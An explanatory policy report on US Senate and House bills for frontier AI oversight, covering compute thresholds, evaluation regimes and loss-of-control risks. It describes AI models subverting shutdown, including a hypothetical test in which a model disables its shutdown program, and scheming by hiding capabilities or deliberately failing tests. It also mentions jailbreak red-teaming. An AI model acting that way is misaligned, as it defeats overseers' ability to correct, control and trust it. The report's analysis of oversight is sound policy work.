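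The institute admitted that its main proposal was difficult. To test for misuse, experts pick the most dangerous actions and see whether an amateur can perform them with the model's help. A test for autonomy has to establish everything the model can do by itself, and nobody knew how to be sure of drawing out a model's full abilities. Because nobody could yet perform such a test well, there was a fair argument against making a licence depend on passing it, but the senators could still have required developers to run the best available tests and report the results.

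### How quickly a fixed threshold ages

The institute also objected to leaving the compute threshold at 10^26 while algorithms improve. By its estimate, the compute needed for a given capability halves about every eight months. To keep covering models as capable as those at the original threshold, the overseer would have to lower the number at the same pace. After *t* months it would be:

threshold = 10^26 × (1/2)^(t/8)

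- After 8 months: 5 × 10^25.
- After 16 months: 2.5 × 10^25.
- After 24 months: 1.25 × 10^25.

The threshold halves three times in two years, falling to an eighth of its starting value. The developer with 50,000 chips would reach the new threshold in about seven days instead of 58. If efficiency doubled only once a year, the threshold would fall to 2.5 × 10^25 after two years, twice as high as under the faster rate.

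The university laboratory with 500 chips would cross the lower threshold in about two years instead of almost 16. Some small developers might therefore come under rules written for the largest companies, although the senators had promised not to keep new entrants out. The institute wanted regulation to be based on capability eventually, and accepted compute as a stand-in in the meantime.

### Objections from industry and opponents of regulation

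IBM opposed licences outright. Chris Padilla, its vice president for government affairs, argued that the government should instead make developers and users of AI legally liable for the harm they cause. He also defended open release, saying that many outside developers can find dangers in a model that a single company would miss. He spoke shortly before as many as 100 IBM executives travelled to Washington to meet lawmakers, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024). IBM and its subsidiaries spent $5.6 million lobbying Congress on AI and other issues in 2023.

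Liability gives companies a better reason to prevent ordinary harm than the harms the four senators had in mind, because the damage from an engineered epidemic could exceed what any company could pay, and the victims would struggle to prove which chatbot had helped the attacker. The case for openness is stronger because outside experts do find flaws, although nobody can then recall the flawed copies. The framework would also have allowed open release if the developer first showed that the risk was low.

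Nicholas Reese of New York University told PYMNTS, in *Proposed Federal AI Oversight Plan Faces Hurdles, Experts Say*, that Commerce and NIST "are not set up as 'oversight' agencies" and would need new legal powers. He was right, but the senators were asking Congress to grant those powers. His more serious objection was that creating a new agency would be "an extreme step" and would add another layer of approval for AI used by the military and intelligence services, which need to move quickly. The framework did not exempt them. Reese would have given the work to the Homeland Security office that counters weapons of mass destruction.

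Jon Clay of the cybersecurity company Trend Micro raised concerns about foreign competition. He did not want a completely hands-off approach, but argued that other countries would press ahead and the United States should not hold back its own developers. His concern was reasonable because the framework would have delayed some releases, but its security standards would also have made it harder for those countries to steal American models.

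The broadest objection came from people who opposed AI licences on principle. *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products*, from the free-market group Americans for Prosperity, called licensing "a backhanded attempt to license speech". The paper was about licensing in general rather than the senators' plan. The group warned that an agency able to withhold licences could press companies to follow the government's wishes on other matters. The four senators had partly anticipated this by limiting the evaluation to four threats. However, "sufficient safeguards" is a matter of judgment, and an official who wanted to punish a company could have judged its safeguards more harshly.

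Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, made the opposing case in a report that Roll Call quoted. He argued that AI advances faster than Congress legislates, so a government that waits for concrete harm will almost certainly regulate too late. This is a good reason to write rules early, but it does not settle whether those rules should include a licence. The bill the senators eventually produced did not include one.

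### The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act

The four senators and Hassan introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024), on 19 December 2024. The bill's title replaced the framework's reference to mitigating extreme risks with one to keeping ahead of other countries. In April, Romney had spoken of risks to "national security and our humanity at large". In December he mentioned only national security, and offered the bill as a starting point for Congress and "the incoming administration", according to Senator Hassan's office (*Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*). Donald Trump had won the presidency and Republicans had won the Senate six weeks earlier.

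The bill settled who would be in charge by directing Commerce to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office within 180 days. An Under Secretary with national security experience, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would lead it. Eight other departments and agencies, including Energy and the National Security Agency, would help with its work and lend it staff. The office could hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil-service rules on appointments and pay, which would have helped it compete with AI companies for engineers. The bill authorised $50 million, but Congress would have had to appropriate the money separately.

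The sponsors also added radiological weapons to the list of threats. The framework had omitted them, even though its supporting letter gave the example of a dirty bomb, which is radiological rather than nuclear.

#### A take-home test instead of a licence

The biggest change was in how a model would reach the public. Hassan's office described the new procedure as a "take-home test", because the government would write the test and the developer would run it. The procedure had four steps:

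1. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Under Secretary would design the evaluation, along with a standard way of scoring the results.
2. A developer that wanted to release a covered model would run the evaluation, then send in the results with written notice of its plans.
3. The Under Secretary could open a review, and would have 90 days to finish it. Nothing required a review of every model.
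4. If the safeguards were inadequate, the Under Secretary could prohibit the release, with an explanation. The developer could then ask for another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

The evaluation would measure how much a model added to what people could already do. The Under Secretary had to establish a "baseline risk", meaning a person's ability to create one of the five kinds of threat without a frontier model. Suppose 10 out of 100 biology students can complete test tasks with a search engine, and 40 out of another 100 can do so with the model. The baseline is 10%, and the model has added 30 percentage points. If only 10 students in the second group had succeeded, the model would have added nothing, even if some of its answers looked alarming. Comparing results with a baseline addressed a weakness in the research behind the framework, which had often shown that a model could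 produce dangerous information without showing that it made much difference.

Hassan's office said the bill would "ensure a presumption of approval". That phrase is not in the bill's text, but the procedure has much the same effect. The framework would have barred a developer from releasing anything until the overseer approved it, whereas the bill would let the developer go ahead unless the Under Secretary refused. The Under Secretary would lose the power to refuse by failing to notify the developer within five days of finishing a review.

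The bill also had a serious gap. It forbade the release of a model that the Under Secretary had prohibited, but did not clearly require developers to wait for a decision. A company could have submitted its results and published the weights the next day, and a prohibition 90 days later would have come too late to recall them. The Secretary of Commerce could have closed the gap with a regulation on timing, which the bill allowed but did not require. The bill dropped the framework's tiers as well. The Under Secretary could block a model or allow its release, but could not approve it for vetted customers only.

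#### Standards, hardware and penalties

Developers would also have had duties before the test. The Under Secretary would have issued mandatory standards for red-teaming, which is structured adversarial testing meant to bring out a model's dangerous behaviour. These standards would have applied during training and to the choice of training data. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would have set rules for protecting model weights from theft. Developers would have had to follow both and report how they did so, but would no longer have had to notify anyone before starting a training run.

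The bill was more precise about hardware than the framework. Chip sellers and cloud companies would have to collect the names, locations and true owners of foreign customers, and report suspicious ones. Owners of very large data centres would have to report the sites' locations to the office. The cut-off was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second, at which a data centre could in principle perform 10^26 operations in less than 12 days.

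That cut-off was high enough to exclude some data centres where companies could train covered models. The 50,000 chips in the earlier example perform 2 × 10^19 operations a second in practice. If that is 40% of their theoretical maximum, the maximum is 5 × 10^19, half the reporting level. Their owner could train a covered model in 58 days in a data centre below the reporting level.

Under the bill, anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. A company that broke any other rule could be fined up to $1 million a day, even if it did so unknowingly. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported the bill, argued in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024) that it would provide "a great deal of security at little or no cost to innovation." The burden on developers would indeed have been modest,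 since most could have expected to release their models on schedule. The security benefit would have depended on the test, which the Under Secretary had yet to design, and on how often the office used its discretion to review the results.

### Loss of control stayed outside the bill

The sponsors had seven months to consider the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's response and adopted little of it. The bill expressly barred the Under Secretary from requiring the evaluation to test for anything except chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. Its definition of red-teaming included "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", but only if they related to those five risks.

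The test might still have caught some dangerous models by accident. A system able to break into computers without help would probably have scored badly on cyber risk, whoever was giving it orders. But the office would have seen those results only when the developer wanted to deploy the model, which the bill defined as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. If a company kept a model for its own engineers and the model copied itself to a server abroad, the company would not have deployed it and so would never have had to run the test.

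The definition of a covered model made this worse because it required the model to be "accessible to users in the United States". Read literally, that excludes a model still in training, even though the red-teaming standards were supposed to apply during training. The drafters probably did not intend this, since they defined a developer to include someone preparing a training run, but a company's lawyers could have used the ambiguity.

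The sponsors partly followed the institute on audits. Developers would still have assessed themselves, but the government would have set the questions, judged the answers and been able to request more material. The sponsors kept the threshold at 10^26 and told the Secretary of Commerce to recommend changes to Congress at least every two years, based on what models could do. The institute had wanted the regulator to be able to change the threshold quickly without Congress. By the institute's estimate of progress, the right threshold could have fallen to an eighth of the legal one by the time the first recommendation arrived, and Congress would then have had to pass another bill to change it.

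Some supporters nevertheless believed the bill covered both dangers. According to MacKenzie, in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation announced it as protection against the "misuse and misalignment" of frontier models. But the limit on the evaluation excluded misalignment (unintended goals) except where it overlapped with one of the five threats.

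### Fifteen days in the Commerce Committee

The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, and nothing more happened. AIP's science legislation tracker, *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, lists only the bill's introduction. The bill expired when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025. The committee had no realistic chance to hold a hearing and a markup in the 15 days available, which included Christmas. The Center for AI Policy acknowledged that the bill had come too late and called it a blueprint for 2025.

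Romney had said in June that a bill was unlikely to pass that year "because we move as slow as molasses", particularly before an election. The sponsors' best opportunity was the annual defence act. In September, Axios' *The tech provisions in the Senate NDAA amendment package* (2024) described it as one of the only bills left that could carry new policy before that Congress ended. Reed was better placed than most senators to use it because he chaired the Armed Services Committee. Akin's *Senate Leaders File NDAA Package with AI Provisions* (2024) reported that he and the committee's senior Republican, Roger Wicker of Mississippi, filed a package of 93 amendments that month, several of them on AI. But the sponsors spent those months turning their framework into a bill, which they introduced a day after the Senate passed the defence act.

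An earlier bill might also have failed, because it would have created a regulator with power over private companies, a much larger step than the modest provisions that usually pass as part of the defence act. The senators' letter had also failed to persuade the working group, its first audience. Roll Call found that the group's roadmap mentioned severe harm from AI only once, as a worry of some participants at one of its briefings.

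### The sponsors after Romney's retirement

Romney, the bill's lead sponsor and one of its two Republicans, had announced in 2023 that he would not seek another term, and he left the Senate on the day the bill expired. His successor, John Curtis, joined Jerry Moran on the Commerce Committee. Ted Cruz of Texas was its new chairman, according to the membership list in the committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2025). Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that Cruz wanted federal rules mainly to prevent a patchwork of state laws. A bill to give the Commerce Department power over releases would therefore have needed the support of a chairman with different priorities.

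The wider political mood had also changed since 2023, when OpenAI was calling for licences. By the time the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) published *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government was worried about overregulation and was opposing state attempts to regulate frontier AI. On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order, which was the source of the 10^26 threshold.

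Hassan and Reed turned to narrower measures. In 2025, Hassan and the Indiana Republican Jim Banks introduced the Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act. It would spend $10 million over five years on two research competitions, according to *Senators Hassan, Banks Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Increase AI Security*, published by Hassan's office. One would reward work on making models harder to manipulate, and the other would reward work on interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its decisions. Interpretability might eventually help developers detect unintended goals, which the 2024 bill did not address. The bill would place no duties on companies, and its budget was small, averaging $2 million a year.

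Reed came closer to the problem of control in June 2026, in the military AI bill he wrote with Chris Coons. The bill would ban AI from making nuclear launch decisions and require that people can monitor any autonomous system the Pentagon deploys, detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off by hand, according to *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (Senator Coons's office, 2026). The 2024 framework had no equivalent for civilian models. Reed also called for international norms covering both military and civilian AI where full human control is essential. The four senators behind the framework had hoped for international coordination too, but their bill contained nothing on it.

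KSL's *As US pushes to 'win' AI race* reported that Romney, now out of Congress, has since rejoined the debate over AI regulation with a post on X. Other members have written loss of control into their own bills. Hawley and Blumenthal included it in their 2025 testing bill, which kept the 10^26 threshold. *The Frontier Act* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office, is one of several later proposals for a regulator in the Commerce Department. Its July 2026 text covers the risk of a model "evading control" by its developer or user.

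## Hawley and Blumenthal's bill for mandatory federal testing

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), on 29 September 2025, almost nine months after the Romney bill expired. It would require developers of frontier models to take part in an Energy Department program that tests for loss of control as well as misuse. The bill would not let officials block a release based on test results. They would report to Congress, which would then decide whether to write permanent rules.

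### From licences to tests

The two senators had first proposed a more ambitious plan. On 8 September 2023 they announced a framework for AI legislation that Blumenthal called "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint", according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) reproduces the text, about a page long. An independent body would license companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, a company would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, handle data properly and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and state attorneys general might share its enforcement powers.

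The rest of the framework dealt with other harms. People harmed by AI could sue its makers, who could not use Section 230, the law that protects internet platforms from liability for what their users post, as a defense. Export controls would keep advanced models and chips from China and Russia. A public database would record serious incidents, and consumers would have a right to human review of decisions that went against them.

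Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of 2023. It took two years, and by then the senators had divided the framework among several bills. In July 2025 they introduced one on the personal data that companies use to train AI, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*. The day after Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue over a harmful AI system as they would over a defective product, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025).

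S. 2938 kept the framework's testing but dropped the licence and the independent body. It left open the possibility of licensing, since it would have the Energy Department advise Congress on whether to adopt it later. Republicans now controlled the Senate and the White House, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 favoured innovation and fewer barriers over safety rules, as FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* noted. Hawley could more easily defend a program that collects evidence than a new agency with the power to withhold licences.

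S. 2938 also provides for less public disclosure than the senators' earlier framework, which included a public database. The bill calls for classified testing and reports to developers and Congress. Blumenthal said the program would provide "the public with the information necessary to benefit from AI promises", but the bill does not require the department to publish its results.

### What developers would owe the government

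The bill covers AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the Romney bill. OpenAI has not published the figure for GPT-4, but outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10^25, well below the threshold. The bill would probably not have covered GPT-4, which the senators used as an example in 2023. The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it, which is as hard as passing a bill.

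A company becomes a covered developer as soon as it takes steps to start a training run of that size. The term also includes anyone who owns or "substantially modifies" a covered system. A small firm that downloads a frontier model and retrains it for its own product might therefore have the same duties as the company that built it.

Covered developers must "participate in the program" and give the department the materials it needs whenever it asks for them. These may include:

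- the system's code;
- the data used to train it;
- the model weights;
- the "interface engine", presumably the software through which people use the model;
- details of its training and design.

A developer may not deploy the system until it has met both duties. As in the Romney bill, deployment means giving access to anyone outside the company. The fine for breaking any of these rules is at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. A developer that withheld its weights for 30 days would owe at least $30 million, even if it had released nothing. The bill has no provision on who imposes the fine or how a developer can contest it.

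A developer complies with the bill by participating in the testing and handing over what officials request, whatever the tests show. The bill contains no safety criteria and no approval step. Early coverage made its bar on deployment sound stricter than it is. Nextgov reported that a model would have to meet the bill's "required safety criteria", and Reason described a system of "testing and approval before deployment".

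However, the bill does not define participation. An Energy Secretary might decide that a developer has not participated until every test is finished, and the bill sets no deadline for the tests. Officials could also keep asking for more material. They would have no explicit power to block a model, but they could delay one for a long time.

The Romney bill offers a useful comparison because it used the same threshold and similar penalties to create a different kind of review:

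| | Romney bill (2024) | Hawley and Blumenthal bill (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Department in charge | Commerce | Energy |
| Who runs the tests | The developer | The department, with outside testers where feasible |
| Power to prohibit a release over test results | Yes | No |
| Time limit for a review | 90 days | None |
| Daily fine | Up to $1 million | At least $1 million |
| Money authorised | $50 million | None |

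### What the department would owe Congress

The Energy Secretary would have 90 days to set up the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The bill gives no separate starting date for developers' duties, and PRIA, a service that tracks legislation, interprets them in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* as applying from the day the bill becomes law. On that reading, a company ready to release a model 30 days after enactment would have to participate in a program that might not exist yet. Congress could fix this by starting the duties when the program opens.

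Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent federal oversight, and then update it every year. It would have to cover standards, certification, licensing, improvements in algorithms, automated monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, and whether a new agency is necessary. If the program opened on its last permitted day, officials would have 270 days to recruit testers, examine models and draft the recommendation. The first version would probably be based on tests of only a few models.

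The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The sunset reassures members who fear a permanent bureaucracy and gives Congress a deadline for reviewing the evidence. But the bill does not require Congress to act on the department's recommendations.

### How the bill defines the dangers

The program's tests would measure how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". That term covers five things, along with any attempt to bring one about:

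- a loss-of-control scenario;
- a risk of "weaponization" by a foreign adversary, a foreign terrorist organisation or another adversary of the US government;
- a threat to critical infrastructure;
- "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets";
- scheming behaviour.

S. 2938 covers far more than the five misuse risks in the Romney bill, but its treatment of misuse is narrower in one way because it depends on who the attacker is. An American who used a chatbot to make a poison for private revenge might not count as an adversary of the government. The bill also doesn't list specific weapons, so the department would have to decide which ones to test for.

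**Loss of control** has seven alternative definitions in the bill, and a system needs to meet only one. Some describe serious behaviour, such as a system that "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms" or pursues goals its designers did not intend. Others include everyday faults. For example, a shoe shop's chatbot that offers a customer a recipe has operated "beyond the scope intended" by its operators. Only one alternative mentions harm, and none requires that people be unable to stop the system, even though that inability is what makes a real loss of control so dangerous. The broad definition causes few problems in a program that gathers data, since testers can record how serious each failure was. But if Congress later copied it into a licensing law, nearly every model would fail.

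**Scheming** means behaviour "to deceive human designers or operators", for example by hiding capabilities or trying to get around oversight. Deception during a test may do no direct damage, but it can make the other results worthless. A model that can write malicious software might deliberately fail to do so when it detects a test, and the testers would report that it was safe. Because the bill lists scheming separately, the department would have to check whether its tests could be trusted.

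The bill defines **artificial superintelligence** as AI that has, or could easily be modified to have, three characteristics. It can work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across most domains, and it may be able to change itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. Because such a system only has to match human performance, the definition is closer to what many researchers call artificial general intelligence than to the usual meaning of superintelligence. The bill directs the department to help Congress judge whether such a system is likely to emerge and to draft options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization". The bill does not ban such systems.

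The clause on civil liberties, competition and jobs reflects the sponsors' wider concerns, especially Hawley's concern for workers, but it is hard to turn into a test. A laboratory can measure whether a model does an accountant's tasks well, but not how many accountants will lose their jobs, because that depends on employers, prices and the law.

### One model from training to release

If the bill became law and the program were running, the developer with 50,000 chips would be covered as soon as it started training a new model, but it would not have to notify anyone. Hawley's office said in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) that developers would have to submit information before deployment. But the bill itself requires them to hand over materials only on request, so officials would first need to know that the model exists.

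In this case they read about it in the press. In the third week they ask for the model's design, a description of its training data and a copy of the unfinished weights. The developer complies. Training passes 10^26 operations on day 58, and the department begins its main tests.

One team tries to jailbreak the model, which means finding prompts that get past its refusals. The bill requires these attempts to be at least as good as the techniques the department expects in the real world. Another team connects the model to a simulated computer network, gives it a long task and schedules a shutdown before the task is complete. The model disables the shutdown program in six of 200 trials (3%). An outside laboratory repeats the experiment without knowing which company made the model and gets a similar result.

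The department then gives the developer a formal report on the risk and recommends a safeguard, such as putting the shutdown control on a computer the model cannot reach. The developer could ignore this advice, start selling the model the next day, and still comply with the bill, because it participated in the testing and supplied everything officials wanted. The department could describe the result in its next annual plan, but by then customers might have been using the model for months.

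If the developer instead keeps the model for its own engineers, the bar on deployment does not apply, because nobody outside the company has access. The developer must still participate and supply materials, so officials could test the model anyway. This narrows the gap that the Romney bill left for internal models.

S. 2938 still leaves officials to discover internal models themselves. At a Senate hearing in September 2026, Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI safety group Apollo Research, proposed a more reliable arrangement in which mandatory evaluations would be built into a company's work during development and internal use, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He also wanted companies to preserve a model's "chain of thought", the written reasoning it produces while working, so that investigators could reconstruct what an agent did and why.

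### Energy Department or Commerce Department?

The Energy Department's main advantage is its national laboratories. They developed the atomic bomb and remain central to the US nuclear deterrent, as CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* explained. The labs have secure buildings, supercomputers, and staff with security clearances and experience with information that could help someone build a weapon. Testing whether a model gives useful nuclear advice requires people who know the correct answers, which they are not allowed to publish.

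The laboratories also have experience with AI. Los Alamos has run OpenAI's models on its Venado supercomputer for nuclear security work, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* reported that Lawrence Livermore and the department's cybersecurity office built a testbed to identify weaknesses in AI models. This work is useful preparation, but testing a model for the power grid is much easier than finding out whether a frontier model will deceive its operators.

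The same projects create a conflict of interest. OpenAI has agreed to work with the department on the Genesis Mission, a federal effort to speed up scientific research with AI, so the department would be judging models from companies whose help it wants. One of its predecessors, the Atomic Energy Commission, had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split the two jobs in 1974, partly because critics thought promotion had weakened safety. The 2023 framework called for strict conflict-of-interest rules, but S. 2938 has no rule separating the testers from the department's AI partnerships.

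Commerce has more experience with the tests themselves. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has worked with AI companies on testing for years. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before deployment, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. These gave it access to major models before and after release, but they did not make the testing public or cover every frontier company, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* pointed out. CIO Dive reported that NIST later took down its May announcement, which suggests that the centre's position was uncertain.

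Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who wrote a different bill on frontier AI, prefers Commerce because its work would be "out in the open where the public can see it" rather than buried in "the national security apparatus", Roll Call reported. Openness would help outside researchers check the government's methods. But a full public report on how a model helped testers design a weapon would also help anyone who wanted to build one, so some results would have to stay secret in either department.

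President Trump's June 2026 order put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of designing classified tests of models' cyber abilities. Commerce had a consulting role, according to the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. S. 2938 would require the Energy Department to build another program alongside that one.

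The national laboratories could reasonably test for nuclear and other classified dangers while CAISI tests for loss of control. Neither department has a long record of testing for loss of control, but CAISI has more contact with the developers. The bill allows outside assessments, so the Energy Department could ask CAISI for help, but nothing in the bill requires the two to cooperate.

### Objections and the sponsors' replies

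#### Delay

Reason argued that developers would waste time "bubble-wrapping their tools" instead of improving them. It also quoted Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, who called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". Hawley described the bill's program as "common-sense testing and oversight", and Blumenthal said AI companies had rushed out unsafe products that "often lack basic due diligence and testing".

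Ball's description overstates the department's formal powers, but delay is a real danger. The bill provides no new funding, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) observed. If the department could afford to test only one model a month while companies submitted two, twelve would be waiting after a year. Whether companies could sell those models in the meantime would depend on what "participate" means. The sponsors could address most of this objection by defining the word, setting a time limit and authorising money for testers.

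Chemical Facility Security News also called the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" and said it was certain to grow into active regulation. The sponsors plainly want the program to lead to rules, since they ask for recommendations on licensing. Those rules would require Congress to pass another law, as would nationalisation, which Reason found ominous. The Secretary could propose taking over an AI company but would gain no power to do it.

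#### Trade secrets

S. 2938 lets the government ask for all of a developer's weights and training methods, which may be the developer's most valuable property. Federal law already makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authority, but it does not stop a foreign spy from stealing them. CSIS warned that closer work between AI companies and the national laboratories raises the cost of intellectual property theft. A stolen frontier model would be a safety problem as well as a commercial loss, because the thief could remove its safeguards.

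Classified testing offers some protection and may be the sponsors' best answer. But the bill sets no security standard for the model weights the department receives, while the Romney bill would have required rules to protect weights held by companies. The department could reduce the danger by testing models on the developers' computers and asking for copies only when it had no alternative.

#### Competition with China

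Reason predicted that Republican support for such measures would set America back "in the global AI race". The White House made a similar argument against regulation in general. In a memo quoted in Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*, the sponsors contrasted their plan with "a hands-off approach to AI". Hawley said that national security must not "take a back seat to AI". The sponsors treat testing as part of national security because a model that a foreign adversary could weaponize would threaten the country no matter who built it.

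How much the bill would slow American companies depends on how long the tests take. A two-week review of a model that took months to train would hardly affect their competitive position, but a six-month queue could. The ban on deployment uses the words "no person," so a Chinese company selling a covered model to Americans would also have to comply. The ban would be much harder to enforce against a foreign laboratory that published its model's weights.

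#### Can tests find the danger?

Even a well-run program could miss a rare failure. If a model behaves dangerously in a fraction *p* of sessions, the chance that testers see it at least once in *n* independent sessions is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a failure occurs once in 10,000 sessions, testers who run 1,000 trials have only a 9.5% chance of seeing it. They would need about 30,000 trials for a 95% chance. If the public then used the model for a million sessions a day, the failure would occur about 100 times a day.

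The formula also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A scheming model would behave differently, and more trials would not expose it. Testers could disguise their experiments as ordinary work, examine the model's reasoning or study its weights for signs of deception. None of these methods can prove that a model is safe, so a clean result is weaker evidence than a bad one.

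The sponsors of S. 2938 say its testing program is meant to give Congress "empirical data, lessons, and insights", which even imperfect tests can supply. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post giving its writer's views rather than the institute's, praised the bill on similar grounds. The writer thought it would give the government "situational awareness" of a fast-changing field and considered its problems small. But the bill does not make a release depend on a clean result, so the government would learn about a dangerous model without gaining the power to stop its release.

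### One new cosponsor and no committee vote

The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, on which neither sponsor sat. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed it as "a serious attempt at creating transparency, accountability, and guardrails", FedScoop reported. No other senator cosponsored the bill for almost six months.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, became the second cosponsor on 19 March 2026, according to PRIA. She chaired a Commerce subcommittee. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), that might be enough to get the bill considered, although industry opposition could still stop it. The Free State Foundation (2026) noted that Blackburn had also put an Energy Department testing program in her own, much larger AI bill. Free-market groups opposed that bill as heavy-handed. It would also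 repeal Section 230 and create new liability for AI developers, which made it a difficult way to pass a testing program that might have attracted more support alone.

Hawley tried to present S. 2938 as a continuation of what the administration was already doing. He supported Trump's June order, which set up voluntary reviews, but said "I would go farther" and make reporting and monitoring mandatory, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). In September he told Roll Call that officials were doing some testing informally and he wanted to "put a little more process around it and firm it up". This gave Republicans a way to support the bill without criticising the president.

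That month, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their companies' products could threaten human existence. Within a week, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders demanding a vote, as Solender reported on 15 September. They cited the recent hacking by rogue AI agents and argued that industry-led evaluations "are not enough" and that Congress could not wait much longer.

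Congressional leaders did not schedule a vote on the bill. Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies could "self-police" and ruled out a moratorium, although S. 2938 would not impose one. Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Senate Majority Leader John Thune was negotiating a separate bill, and his deputy, John Barrasso, told Roll Call that he did not see a solution ready for a vote. Senators of both parties expected no movement on any AI safety bill, according to *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment". By 16 September, the window for passing anything before the midterm elections was "essentially shut", according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

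On the same day, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for more than S. 2938 would provide. In the letter, published by Carson's organisation, ARI (2026), the coalition called for mandatory independent evaluations, binding safety standards set by the government, and freedom for states to add stricter rules. S. 2938 would make evaluations mandatory, but with outside assessments only where feasible, and it has no clause preempting state law. It sets no safety standards, which the coalition considered the minimum for any federal law.

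On 30 September, Hawley chaired a public hearing on rogue AI agents in a Homeland Security subcommittee. His and Blumenthal's bill, S. 2938, was in a different committee. Roll Call reported that Blumenthal used the hearing to urge support for the bill, while Hawley concentrated on one he planned to introduce on liability for reckless AI design and deployment. The testing program might reveal a danger before an agent shut down a hospital's computers, and liability could punish the company afterward. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa, both Republicans on the subcommittee, stressed the need to stay ahead of China. The day before the hearing, AI executives had signed a voluntary safety commitment at the White House that Trump called "morally binding".

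In October, Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's top Democrat, published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. S. 2938 therefore still lacked public backing from either Cantwell or the committee's Republican chairman, Ted Cruz. Legisletter's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, lists the bill's referral to the committee in September 2025 as the latest action. The bill will expire on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

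## The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require the largest AI companies to keep a working way to shut down their systems, and it would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it in an emergency. It would not require testing, unlike Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, which would have the government look for dangers but give it no power to stop a release because of what it found.

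### The two incidents behind the bill

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

Three days later, Anthropic received a government directive barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from both models. The Commerce Department had used export-control law, which can treat sharing sensitive technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The directive gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*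 (2026). The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but said it should do so through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

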